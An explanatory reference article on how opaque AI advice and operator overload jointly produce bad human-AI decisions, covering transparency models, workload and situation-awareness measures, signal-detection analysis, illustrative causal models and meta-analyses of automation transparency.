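# Opaque AI and Overloaded Operators: How the Two Combine to Cause Bad Joint Decisions

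## What do transparency, workload and decision failure mean when people work with AI?

Many AI systems give advice that a person must accept or reject. The person may not know why the system gave the advice, or may be too busy to check it, and often both are true. Most research on this problem comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of it concerns automated decision aids rather than machine learning or language models.

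*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes one such experiment, in which participants managed a convoy of crewed and uncrewed vehicles in a simulated city. A planning aid, RoboLeader, recommended route changes, and participants had to accept or reject each one. At the same time, they had to watch the surroundings for threats and reply to some messages from command while ignoring others that concerned different units. The aid's recommendations came in three versions. The first gave only the recommendation, the second added a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and the third also said when the aid had received that information.

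The participant is the operator, the person who supervises an AI system or makes decisions with its advice. The operator and the AI system form a human-AI team, and the convoy's final route is their joint decision.

### Transparency and opacity

Engineers use the word "transparent" in two nearly opposite senses, "seeing through" and "seeing into" (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*). A remote-controlled robot is transparent in the "seeing through" sense when its operator can work as if there were no machine in between. In the "seeing into" sense, transparency makes the machine more visible to its operator. Work on AI advice needs this second sense, so transparency here means how far the operator can see what the system is doing and why, what outcome it predicts, and its level of confidence. Opacity is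 the lack of transparency.

Researchers disagree about whether transparency belongs to the interface or to the operator. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, defines it as the interface's ability to let an operator understand the system's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Bhaskara defines it as the operator's awareness of such things. If transparency is the operator's awareness, then an operator who is too busy to read an excellent display faces an opaque system by definition, and no experiment could vary opacity and overload separately. If it belongs to the interface, an experimenter can keep the display constant and raise the workload by sending more messages.

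An AI system can be opaque because its interface leaves out information the system has. The shortest RoboLeader message was opaque in this way, because the reason was available to the system but not shown on the screen, and adding one line of text fixes that. A system can also be opaque because nobody understands its model. The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022), part of a report on human-AI teams, describes the black-box techniques behind much recent progress, deep learning in particular, as inherently difficult for people to understand and for machines to inspect. There may be no short, true reason to display for such a model. An explanation, meaning information about why the system produced a particular output, may then be only an approximation, so its faithfulness, or how well it matches the process that produced the output, is in question.

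An operator with access to a system's full reasoning may still not be well informed. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could print the chain of rules behind its conclusion. The National Academies committee considers such explanations unsatisfactory because at best they contain more than the person wants to know, and at worst they rest on a way of reasoning that the person does not follow.

The same committee distinguishes display transparency, a live view of what the system is doing, from explainability, an after-the-fact account of the logic behind an output. It believes operators in fast-moving situations decide mainly from the live display. People can rarely absorb a long explanation while their workload is high, so explanations help them later, by improving their general understanding of the system. These claims are expert judgement, not experimental results.

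Chen and colleagues sorted the information that an interface might show into three levels, which make up the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model:

- Level 1 is the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints that it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the projection.

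For a convoy, a level 1 message would be "take the northern road" and a level 2 message would be "there is dense fog on the current route". A level 3 message might be "arrival ten minutes later, give or take five".

An interface does not need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may manage with levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and the projected outcome, and *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) restates the levels as independent of each other. Experimenters have still mostly added them cumulatively. All 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed compared less transparency with more. A display with an extra level therefore usually showed more information, so it is hard to know whether an effect came from the kind of information or the amount. Sources also differ on where uncertainty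 belongs. The SAT model puts it at level 3, an experiment with a simulated robot squad member added it as a separate fourth step, and the National Academies committee finds it at every stage, from sensor data to forecasts.

### Workload and overload

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the current tasks demand. In *Human Mental Workload*, Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field and found no definition that everyone accepts. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, report that the survey contains 68 definitions. Some define workload by the task, some by the person's effort and some by the resulting performance.

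This capacity includes working memory, where people briefly hold and process information. Longo and colleagues note that it can hold only a little at a time. An operator who wants to check a new route has to keep the recommendation in mind while looking at the map, and a message from command may arrive halfway through.

Operators are overloaded when tasks demand more attention, memory or time than they have. Time is the easiest of these to quantify, and Babaei and colleagues quote one definition of workload as the time a task requires divided by the time available. If messages and threats take up 50 seconds of every minute and checking a route takes another 20, the ratio is 70/60, or about 1.17, and ten seconds of work will not get done.

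This kind of ratio treats all work as interchangeable, which it probably isn't. Multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed, holds that people have several limited pools of attention. Seeing and hearing draw on different pools, as do verbal and spatial work. A driver can therefore listen to directions more easily than read them. If the theory is right, a written explanation will interfere with reading written messages more than the same explanation spoken aloud.

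Researchers mostly measure workload by asking people to rate it, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). The operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance (from good to poor), effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The original procedure weights the six ratings according to 15 paired comparisons, but many researchers now take the simple average. An operator who gives 85, 10, 90, 40, 75 and 60 then gets a score of 60, which hides the 90 for time pressure, even though time pressure could well be the reason for a skipped check.

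Babaei and colleagues collect further objections. A single rating at the end blends peak, average and total workload in unknown proportions, so a short overload in a quiet mission may leave little trace. Ratings also seem to follow an S-shaped curve, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. Finally, a high rating can be a result of poor performance rather than its cause, because people who have performed badly may perceive the work as more demanding.

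Secondary tasks measure spare capacity instead. The experimenter adds a small extra job, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and treats slow responses as a sign that the main task is using up attention. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) point out in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* that this can reveal strain while performance on the main task still looks steady. But the extra job adds some load, and multiple resource theory implies that it will miss strain on mental resources it doesn't use. For example, someone whose eyes are fully occupied might still give quick spoken replies to a tone, and so appear to have plenty of spare capacity.

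Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long, without asking questions or adding a task. Researchers often interpret longer fixations as a sign of heavier processing. Van de Merwe and colleagues found two studies that measured fixation durations at different levels of transparency. In one, fixations grew longer as transparency increased, and in the other they did not change. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because a long look at an explanation may come from careful checking or from confusion.

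The results of these instruments often don't rise and fall together, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. Matthews and colleagues cite a study in which workload ratings and the readings of five physiological sensors were largely independent. They also compared overall NASA-TLX scores with ten performance measures from attention-demanding tasks, and higher workload went with worse performance on only four of them. A finding that transparency "did not increase workload" is therefore only as reliable as the instrument used. If workload was measured with a questionnaire at the end of a mission, the operator may still have been overloaded at the moment of decision.

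### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. This definition comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, and the National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) adopts it. The SAT model took its three levels from the three parts of Endsley's definition. Those levels describe what is on the screen, while situation awareness is what the operator has taken in about both the road and the AI system.

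In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that situation awareness fell by roughly 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles in an inspection task. The result comes from one task, but it fits the idea that a busy operator can have a good display and still understand events poorly.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests how well an operator understands the situation. The experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions with known answers, such as which road the convoy is on, why the aid changed the route, and where the lead vehicle will be in two minutes. The score is the share of correct answers. The method interrupts the task, is hard to use outside a simulator, and covers only what the experimenter thought to ask.

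In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate the demands on their attention (D), their supply of attention (S) and their understanding of the situation (U) after a trial, and the score is U − (D − S). The ratings rely on the operators' own judgement, and operators cannot report what they never noticed. D is also close to workload, so a busier operator will get a lower SART score even if their understanding is unchanged. This makes it hard to use SART to separate the effects of overload from those of opacity.

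The choice between SAGAT and SART can change a conclusion. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, SAGAT showed a benefit of transparency and SART showed none. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, found that question-based methods such as SAGAT have the most extensive evidence of validity, though there are concerns about how practical they are.

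### Decision failure

An operator who must accept or reject advice can make two kinds of error. Misuse is accepting incorrect advice, and disuse is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Chen and colleagues connect both to signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well people tell a signal from noise. In their mapping, correct advice is the signal, accepting it is a hit, and rejecting incorrect advice is a correct rejection.

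Suppose that an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and that the operator responds as follows.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 76 (hits) | 4 (disuse) | 80 |
| Advice is wrong | 12 (misuse) | 8 (correct rejections) | 20 |

The hit rate, the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, is 76/80 = 0.95. The correct rejection rate, the share of incorrect advice that the operator rejects, is 8/20 = 0.40. The operator responds correctly in 84 of 100 cases, compared with the AI system's own accuracy of 80%, but still accepts 12 of the system's 20 errors.

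The 84% is correct only if operators who reject bad advice always find the right answer. This is guaranteed when there are only two plans and one is right, but not when there are more. Chen and colleagues keep a separate category for operators who rightly override the system and then make a mistake of their own. In the example, at least five of the eight overrides must lead to the right answer for the team to do better than the AI system alone. The correct rejection rate of 0.40 is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.64. Any experiment with a fairly reliable system has this problem, because the system makes few errors for people to catch.

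Sensitivity is how well the operator tells correct from incorrect advice, apart from any general tendency to agree. The usual measure is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts (here 0.60), and z converts a proportion to the matching point on a standard normal curve. This gives 1.645 − 0.253, or about 1.39. An operator who could not tell good advice from bad would score zero. The response bias, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures the tendency to agree and is about −0.95 here. A c of zero means no lean either way and a negative c means a lean towards accepting, so this operator leans strongly towards accepting advice.

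That lean improves the operator's overall accuracy. An operator with the same sensitivity and no lean would accept about 76% of the right advice and reject about 76% of the wrong advice. This person would catch 15 of the 20 errors but reject about 19 good recommendations, and overall accuracy would drop to 76%, below that of the AI system on its own. Under the standard model, with four out of five recommendations right and all mistakes equally harmful, 84% is about the best that anyone with a d′ of 1.39 can do. The lean becomes a bad policy when misuse is far more harmful than disuse, as it might be if the wrong road leads into an ambush. Otherwise, the operator can get past 84% only by raising sensitivity, which takes information that separates good advice from bad and the time to use it.

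Chen and colleagues want a transparent interface to raise both the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. They do not expect it to raise trust in every case, because an operator who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

None of these figures shows how the operator reached a decision. Verification means checking the system's advice against other evidence before acting on it, and automation bias means using the system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. An operator with a strong automation bias scores a hit whenever the advice is right, just as a colleague who checked the map first would. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to include enough wrong advice or record which other sources the operator consulted.

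## How could opacity and overload combine to produce a wrong decision?

To catch a wrong recommendation, an operator has to find and interpret evidence about it before the decision is due. Opacity makes the evidence harder to find or interpret, and overload leaves less time and attention for both. The two can combine along four causal routes, and a single bad decision may involve several of them.

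### Opacity creates work

Suppose the convoy's planning aid recommends the northern road and gives no reason. An operator who wants to check this advice has to guess what the aid reacted to, which could be fog, a roadblock, a threat or old data. Each guess means looking at another part of the map or the message log. If the screen shows "dense fog on the current route", the operator only has to check for fog there.

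Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions*, make the same argument about robots in cars. A driver has to guess when a robot's intentions are unclear, and the robot can save the driver that effort by giving the cause of an unusual road condition. This was part of the reasoning behind their study of 30 drivers, not one of its results. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) uses the term "reconstruction cost" for a similar burden in science, where an author structures an argument once but everyone who wants to verify it has to work through it again.

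People checking AI output often begin with how the system produced it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts verifying AI-generated data analyses. They first checked what the tool had done, and didn't ask whether the result made sense until something looked off. Analysts who can't see the procedure have to judge the result on its own or redo the analysis.

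This extra work can push an operator into overload. The operator in the earlier example had 70 seconds of work for every minute, including 20 seconds for checking a route. If displaying the AI's reason for the route cut the check to 8 seconds, the work would total 58 seconds and fit within the minute.

### Overload leaves information unused

An explanation on the screen doesn't help an operator who never looks at it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that greater transparency will help only once the operator's attention is on the AI system. It also describes a "multitasking effect", in which organisations often automate a task so that people can do other things, and those other things then draw attention away from overseeing the automation.

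*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies of automated and decision support systems, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention.

Even an operator who looks at the explanation may not be able to use it. A message from command might interrupt them as they read, or they might read that there is fog on the current route but forget an earlier report that the fog had cleared.

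Extra demands don't always have this effect. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which neither task complexity nor interruptions changed the number of automation bias errors.

### Added information uses up capacity

Displaying more information to reduce opacity also gives the operator more to read. Wang and colleagues note that long descriptions and complex animations may take extra mental effort to process. An explanation saves work overall only if processing it takes less effort than what the operator would have done without it.

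Suppose an operator checks 30% of an opaque system's recommendations and spends 20 seconds on each check, an average of 6 seconds per recommendation. A good explanation then cuts each check to 8 seconds, and the operator starts checking every recommendation. The average rises to 8 seconds, so total checking time goes up by a third even though each check is shorter. The extra checks may well be worth the time, but they leave the operator less time for other tasks, such as watching for threats.

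An explanation that takes time to read but doesn't help the operator judge the advice is worse than no explanation, because it only adds work.

### Operators who cannot check fall back on a blanket rule

Operators who can't see the reason for a recommendation and have no time to work it out still have to respond. They can judge the recommendation only by their general impression of how reliable the system is. That impression is the same for every recommendation, so they may end up accepting them all or ignoring them all.

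If 80 of 100 recommendations are right, an operator who accepts them all has a hit rate of 1 and a correct rejection rate of 0. An operator who ignores them all avoids the 20 errors but loses the 80 good recommendations. Both operators have a sensitivity of zero because neither distinguishes right recommendations from wrong ones.

Which rule does less harm depends on how reliable the system is and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, *M* the harm from one misuse and *D* the harm from one disuse, accepting all advice does less harm than rejecting it all when (1 − *p*)*M* < *pD*. With *p* at 0.8, this is true as long as a misuse is less than four times as harmful as a disuse. With *p* at 0.5, it is true only if a misuse is less harmful than a disuse.

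People have adopted rules of this kind in research on alarm systems, which are simpler than AI advisers. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran experiments in which participants could not cross-check alarms. When half of the alarms or fewer were right, most participants settled on strategies that left many alarms unanswered. Letting participants check whether an alarm was valid greatly reduced the problem, although workload from other tasks affected how much it helped.

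Some operators instead check everything. Wiczorek and Manzey point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that ignoring alarms harms safety, while cross-checking all of them reduces productivity. An overloaded operator doesn't have time to check them all.

### Why people skip checks they could make

People also skip checks even when they have the time and information to do them. One explanation is that people are "cognitive misers", who avoid mental effort and use shortcuts that seem good enough. If this fully explains the skipped checks, operators will accept too much advice unless something makes them think, such as an interface that delays the AI system's answer.

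*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people are strategic about when to check an AI's advice. In its cost-benefit account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, mostly without being aware of it, and accept the advice unchecked when checking doesn't seem worth the effort.

A simple version of the account is that a check is worthwhile when

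*e* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *e* is how often the operator believes the system is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check exposes an error, *L* is the loss from acting on an error and *C* is the cost of the check. (This ignores the risk that a check leads the operator to reject good advice.)

Suppose the operator believes the system is wrong 20% of the time, a check exposes 70% of errors, and avoiding an error is worth 100 seconds of work. A check is then worth 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14 seconds, so the operator will make an 8-second check but skip a 20-second one. Opacity can therefore discourage checking by making it slower. It can also make checks less likely to expose errors. If a check exposes only 30% of errors, it is worth only 6 seconds.

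When an operator is overloaded, a check takes time away from other urgent work, so each second is more valuable. If a second is worth twice as much as usual, even the 8-second check is equivalent to a 16-second check under a normal workload, and the operator skips it.

How much a check seems worth also depends on how often the operator thinks the system is wrong. Someone who puts the error rate at only 5% will judge the same check to be worth 3.5 seconds. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites evidence that people overestimate what language models know, which would lead them to check too little even when they have time.

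Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, participants who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong suggestions in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, but the path made no difference in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 mazes. This fits the account, because a small maze takes little effort to solve, while in a large maze it is much easier to check whether a line hits a wall than to find the way out. In later studies, explanations reduced misuse more when they were easier to follow, and participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers earned them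 more money.

The support is only partial, because the researchers had also predicted a benefit in the medium mazes and didn't find one. Mazes are also unusually well suited to explanations, because a line through a wall proves the answer wrong. And the participants had one difficult task rather than several competing ones, so the studies show how effort affects checking but didn't test overload.

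Many explanations don't make an AI's answer easier to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on false answers from AI advisers, says that an answer takes less effort to verify when it cites a source, whereas an explanation may only make the answer feel complete.

Studies of automated decision support suggest that checking can take too much effort even for someone with a single task. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care. They found automation bias during multitasking and also in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where verifying the automation was complicated. The usual view in human factors had been that the bias occurs only during multitasking. They caution that few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control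 condition.

Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi directly examined how much participants verified in the prescribing experiment. Participants verified less when they had decision support, and when the support was wrong, those who verified less made more prescribing errors. We would expect this from the cost-benefit account, because checking seems less useful when an aid is usually right.

One result from the alarm experiments fits less well. The benefit of validity information depended on the workload from other tasks, but not on how much effort a cross-check took. The tasks an operator has to neglect while checking may matter more than the effort of the check.

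People may also skip a check because they are unable to do it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of people who use language models, a quarter of participants said they decided whether to verify an answer based on the possible consequences of an error, which seems to fit the cost-benefit account. 11% said they never verified. But in most cases where people didn't verify, the reason seemed to be a lack of expertise. These are self-reports, which may differ from what people do.

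### How the problems might feed each other over time

The four routes describe a single decision, but its effects can carry over into later ones. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) draw on literature from health care, journalism, defence and other fields to describe how this might happen. They divide working with AI into four stages: allocating tasks, interacting with the system, giving and receiving feedback, and long-term adoption. They sort the risks into six clusters: miscalibrated trust, cognitive burden, unclear accountability, loss of skill, misaligned goals, and anxiety or stress about AI.

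Having to interpret and verify opaque output adds to people's cognitive load, which encourages shortcuts and leads them to rely on the system more than its reliability justifies. Over time, they lose skill and become more dependent on the system. Ahmed and colleagues also propose a cycle in which exhausted workers hand more tasks to AI. If they are right, operators could become worse at checking the system's output even if the interface and the number of tasks stay the same.

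According to the taxonomy, a remedy for one risk can make another worse. Detailed explanations can overload people and so reinforce automation bias, an effect the researchers call the "explainable AI paradox". Making people engage more actively with each recommendation can reduce automation bias but increase workload and frustration.

Ahmed and colleagues offer a conceptual synthesis and did not test the cascades. They write that the strength and direction of the proposed links remain largely untested. The proposed link from cognitive burden to misplaced trust also doesn't show whether opacity does more harm to a busy operator than to one with time to spare.

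### Two models of joint causes

Opacity and overload can jointly cause a wrong decision in different ways. Two small models lead to opposite conclusions about how much each cause matters when the other is present. Both models are illustrations created for this reference, and their numbers are invented.

In the two-step model, an operator catches an AI error with probability *v* × *d*, where *v* is the probability that the operator checks the advice and *d* is the probability that a check reveals the error. High load lowers *v* from 0.9 to 0.3, and opacity lowers *d* from 0.7 to 0.3.

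| | Transparent system (*d* = 0.7) | Opaque system (*d* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Low load (*v* = 0.9) | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| High load (*v* = 0.3) | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Opacity alone lowers the catch rate by 0.36, and high load alone lowers it by 0.42. These drops add up to 0.78, but opacity and high load together lower the rate by only 0.54, from 0.63 to 0.09. The combination is still the worst of the four situations. The combined drop is smaller than the sum because making a check harder has no effect when the operator skips it anyway.

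Transparency therefore raises the catch rate less when load is high (by 0.12) than when it is low (by 0.36). Its relative effect is the same at both levels, multiplying the catch rate by about 2.3, so researchers could disagree about whether opacity and overload interact depending on whether they report differences or ratios.

The cost-benefit account implies that opacity also affects the decision to check, which the model leaves out. Suppose that an overloaded operator with an opaque system checks only 10% of the time. The catch rate then falls to 0.03, and the total damage is 0.60, still less than the 0.78 obtained by adding the separate damages. The total could never reach 0.78, because the catch rate was only 0.63 with neither problem present. Two causes can do more damage together than the sum of their separate damages only if each leaves a good deal of performance intact when it acts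 alone.

In the deadline model, neither opacity nor high load alone reduces performance, but together they leave the operator too little time to finish a check. A check takes 8 seconds with a transparent system and 20 seconds with an opaque one. The operator has 25 seconds under low load and 12 seconds under high load, and always catches the error if there is time to finish the check.

| | Transparent system (8 seconds) | Opaque system (20 seconds) |
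|---|---|---|
| Low load (25 seconds) | Caught | Caught |
| High load (12 seconds) | Caught | Missed |

In this case, opacity and overload are each harmless alone, but together they guarantee a failure. Transparency therefore makes a difference only when the operator is overloaded.

The pattern holds when checking times vary somewhat, as they do in practice. Suppose they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, around a mean of 8 seconds for a transparent system and 20 seconds for an opaque one. Under low load, the catch rates are about 1.00 with the transparent system and 0.84 with the opaque one. Under high load, they are 0.79 and 0.05. Opacity alone lowers the catch rate by 0.16 and load alone lowers it by 0.21, but both together lower it by 0.95.

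*PA-User* (2026), a proposal for simulating people who read AI-generated content, uses a similar threshold. The simulated user has an effort budget between 0 and 1, and each check uses more of it when errors are harder to detect. The user cannot verify an item that requires more effort than remains. The budget recovers only at the end of a session, so earlier checks can rule out later ones. For example, if each check uses 0.3, a user with a full budget can verify three items but not a fourth, however important it is. The simulation assumes that attention runs out in this way, and testing that assumption would require evidence from real operators.

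### What a two-by-two experiment would show

An experimenter can compare these possibilities by testing a transparent and an opaque version of the same system, each under low and high load. The third possibility is addition, in which opacity and load each subtract a fixed amount. The row for addition below assumes these amounts are 0.20 for opacity and 0.30 for load.

| | Transparent, low load | Opaque, low load | Transparent, high load | Opaque, high load | Gain from transparency, low load | Gain from transparency, high load |
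|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two-step model | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Deadline model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose catch rate is plotted against load, with one line for each system. The lines are parallel if the effects of opacity and load add together. As load rises, the lines get closer together under the two-step model and further apart under the deadline model.

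The experiment would need many wrong recommendations to show which pattern is real. In the two-step model, the gain from transparency is 0.24 smaller under high load than under low load. If responses are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.18 with 20 wrong recommendations in each of the four conditions, so the experiment would probably miss it. With 100 in each condition, the standard error falls to about 0.08, and the difference becomes fairly easy to detect.

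The catch rate is also not enough by itself, because operators who run out of time may start rejecting all advice and "catch" every error without checking anything. The experimenter also has to include correct advice and calculate sensitivity, which would be zero for these operators. Recording whether operators opened the relevant information would help show whether load stopped them from checking or made their checks fail.

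The result can also depend on which load levels the experimenter chooses. In the deadline model, transparency helps only when the operator has at least 8 seconds but less than 20. If an experimenter gives operators 12 seconds under low load and 6 under high load, transparency has its full effect under low load and no effect under high load, because nobody can finish even the short check in 6 seconds. The gain from transparency therefore shrinks as load rises, as it does in the two-step model. To tell the two models apart, the experimenter would need at least three levels of load, including one that leaves enough time to check the opaque system.

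## Does seeing an AI system's reasoning improve people's decisions?

The two models above are based on the assumption that an operator catches more errors when the system is transparent. Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 articles for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. The 17 that met their criteria used automated aids and simulated robots, and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. Nine came from military research, and the others covered driving, aviation, civil defence, nuclear power and robotics. The review left out work on explaining algorithms in less dangerous settings, such as loan applications, so its findings may not carry over to machine learning.

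### The early experiments

In six studies the operators accepted or rejected a system's proposals, in five they supervised a system and stepped in when needed, and in six they only watched.

The results were best when the system made proposals for people to accept or reject. Three studies found that transparency helped people both to accept right proposals and to reject wrong ones, one found no effect, and none found a rise in workload. With more transparency, people took longer to respond in one study, less time in two, and about the same time in another. Airline pilots who judged proposed diversions to other airports checked the plans less when the planner was more transparent. The studies in which people only watched the system provide little evidence about decisions, because participants didn't have to make any.

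Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness, and some found an improvement while others found no difference. In one study, people monitored a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. When the display also showed hazards, constraints and uncertainties, they understood and predicted events better. In another, people guided a robot along a track. Some read only that the robot had detected an obstacle and was turning, while others also read that it was turning to avoid a collision. The added reason made no difference to situation awareness, perhaps because anyone could have guessed it. An experimenter can add a level of transparency without giving the operator any new information.

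Workload rose in only two studies. In the squad robot experiment, people's eyes rested on the display for longer at a time. In the experiment with the robot on the track, NASA-TLX scores rose, mainly because participants rated physical demand higher. The experimenters suggested that participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort. Workload fell in several other studies.

These results have some large caveats. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without experience of the job. Sample sizes ran from 10 to 176, and an experiment in which ten people try both displays has only about a 29% chance of detecting a moderate effect. Only five studies measured situation awareness, workload and performance together. Many studies reported too few statistics for van de Merwe and colleagues to calculate an average effect, so their review counts a null result from a tiny study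 the same as one from a large study.

### Nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies in which licensed crews operated a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. These are among the few experiments with real experts.

The first two studies dealt with interlocks, controllers, protection systems and other automation that controls single components. In the transparent version, the display showed the automation's activity next to the component it controlled. Crews also had detailed views of controllers and programs, and heard spoken messages about what the automation was doing. Crews with this version responded faster when something went wrong, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and rated their workload as lower. Their self-rated situation awareness improved only in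 the second study, where the messages covered why equipment had failed. In the first study, the messages covered only what had failed.

In the third study, the automation carried out whole procedures to start up the plant from cold. The crew watched and intervened when the automation was interrupted. Crews in the transparent condition had two extra displays showing the current step, alerts, upcoming actions and past activity. The other crews had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings. The extra displays didn't improve situation awareness, workload or goal achievement, and crews who had them detected fewer deviations and verified less information.

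Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews may not have had the capacity to monitor the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays may have drawn attention away from the plant. The third study changed both the type of automation and where the information appeared, so it can't show which change mattered. Putting the same information into the crew's existing displays could test this. Until someone runs that experiment, the good results from the first two studies are a weak guide to AI agents that carry out whole procedures, because such agents have more in common with the automation in the third study.

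### Two meta-analyses that seem to disagree

A meta-analysis puts the results of many studies on one scale and averages them. A common scale is the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, found that transparency had a very large benefit. Their figures are reported in Short (2026), *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a thesis that Wickens co-supervised. Adding transparency or increasing its level lowered error rates by 0.99 standard deviations, and raised trust by 0.81 and dependence on the automation by 0.45. If errors follow a normal curve, the average person with the transparent version makes fewer errors than about 84%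 of people without it.

In doctoral research at the University of Toronto, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies of task performance for *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

The two analyses asked different questions. Sargent and colleagues included any increase in transparency, so a study could compare a bare recommendation with a display that added the system's reasons, predictions and uncertainty all at once. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, wanted the studies to make similar comparisons. She found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, and sorted them by how many types of information the transparent version added. The ten studies in her analysis each added only one type. We would expect one type to have a smaller effect than several.

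She also had only ten studies, while she counts 81 in the analysis by Sargent and colleagues. An invented example shows how much the number of studies matters. Suppose the true effect of transparency averages 0.3 across systems, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each study has about 50 participants in two groups. The table shows what a typical meta-analysis would find.

| | 10 studies | 81 studies |
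|---|---|---|
| Estimated average effect | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | −0.06 to 0.66 | 0.17 to 0.43 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new system | −0.93 to 1.53 | −0.70 to 1.30 |

With ten studies, the confidence interval includes zero, so the researcher can't rule out an average benefit of zero, but the same average from 81 studies is clearly above zero. Rajabiyazdi's result is therefore compatible with a real benefit, though perhaps not one as large as 0.99.

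The last row shows the range of effects a designer might expect from a new system. This range barely narrows as studies accumulate, because the effect itself differs from one system to another. Rajabiyazdi similarly concludes that there is little evidence for transparency as a general principle. However, she had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

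A benefit of 0.99 also looks high compared with the results of the experiments with uninhabited vehicles described below. The researchers who ran them used 0.43 as the typical effect on accuracy from their earlier work when they planned a new study. Transparent decision aids probably help on average, but by less than Sargent and colleagues' figure, and the average doesn't reliably predict the benefit of any particular system.

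Sargent and colleagues also compared routine operation with recovery after the automation fails. Transparency lowered error rates in both, but by less than half as much in failure recovery (0.44) as in routine tasks (1.02). It also raised people's dependence on the automation more in failure recovery (0.92) than in routine tasks (0.22).

Most of this evidence concerns conventional automation, but Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment with a machine learning model that predicted the condition of parts in a hydraulic system, such as the pump and the cooler. Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged which of three states a part was in. The display showed the weight of each input in the model's prediction, the decision rules behind it, or both. The experiment found no evidence that showing the model's reasons made people rely on it more appropriately or do the task better. However, with 24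 participants, a comparison of two displays has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size is about 0.6 or larger, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### The uninhabited-vehicle task

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and their colleagues in Australia have run a series of experiments with nearly the same task, which makes their results easier to combine. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes the task in detail.

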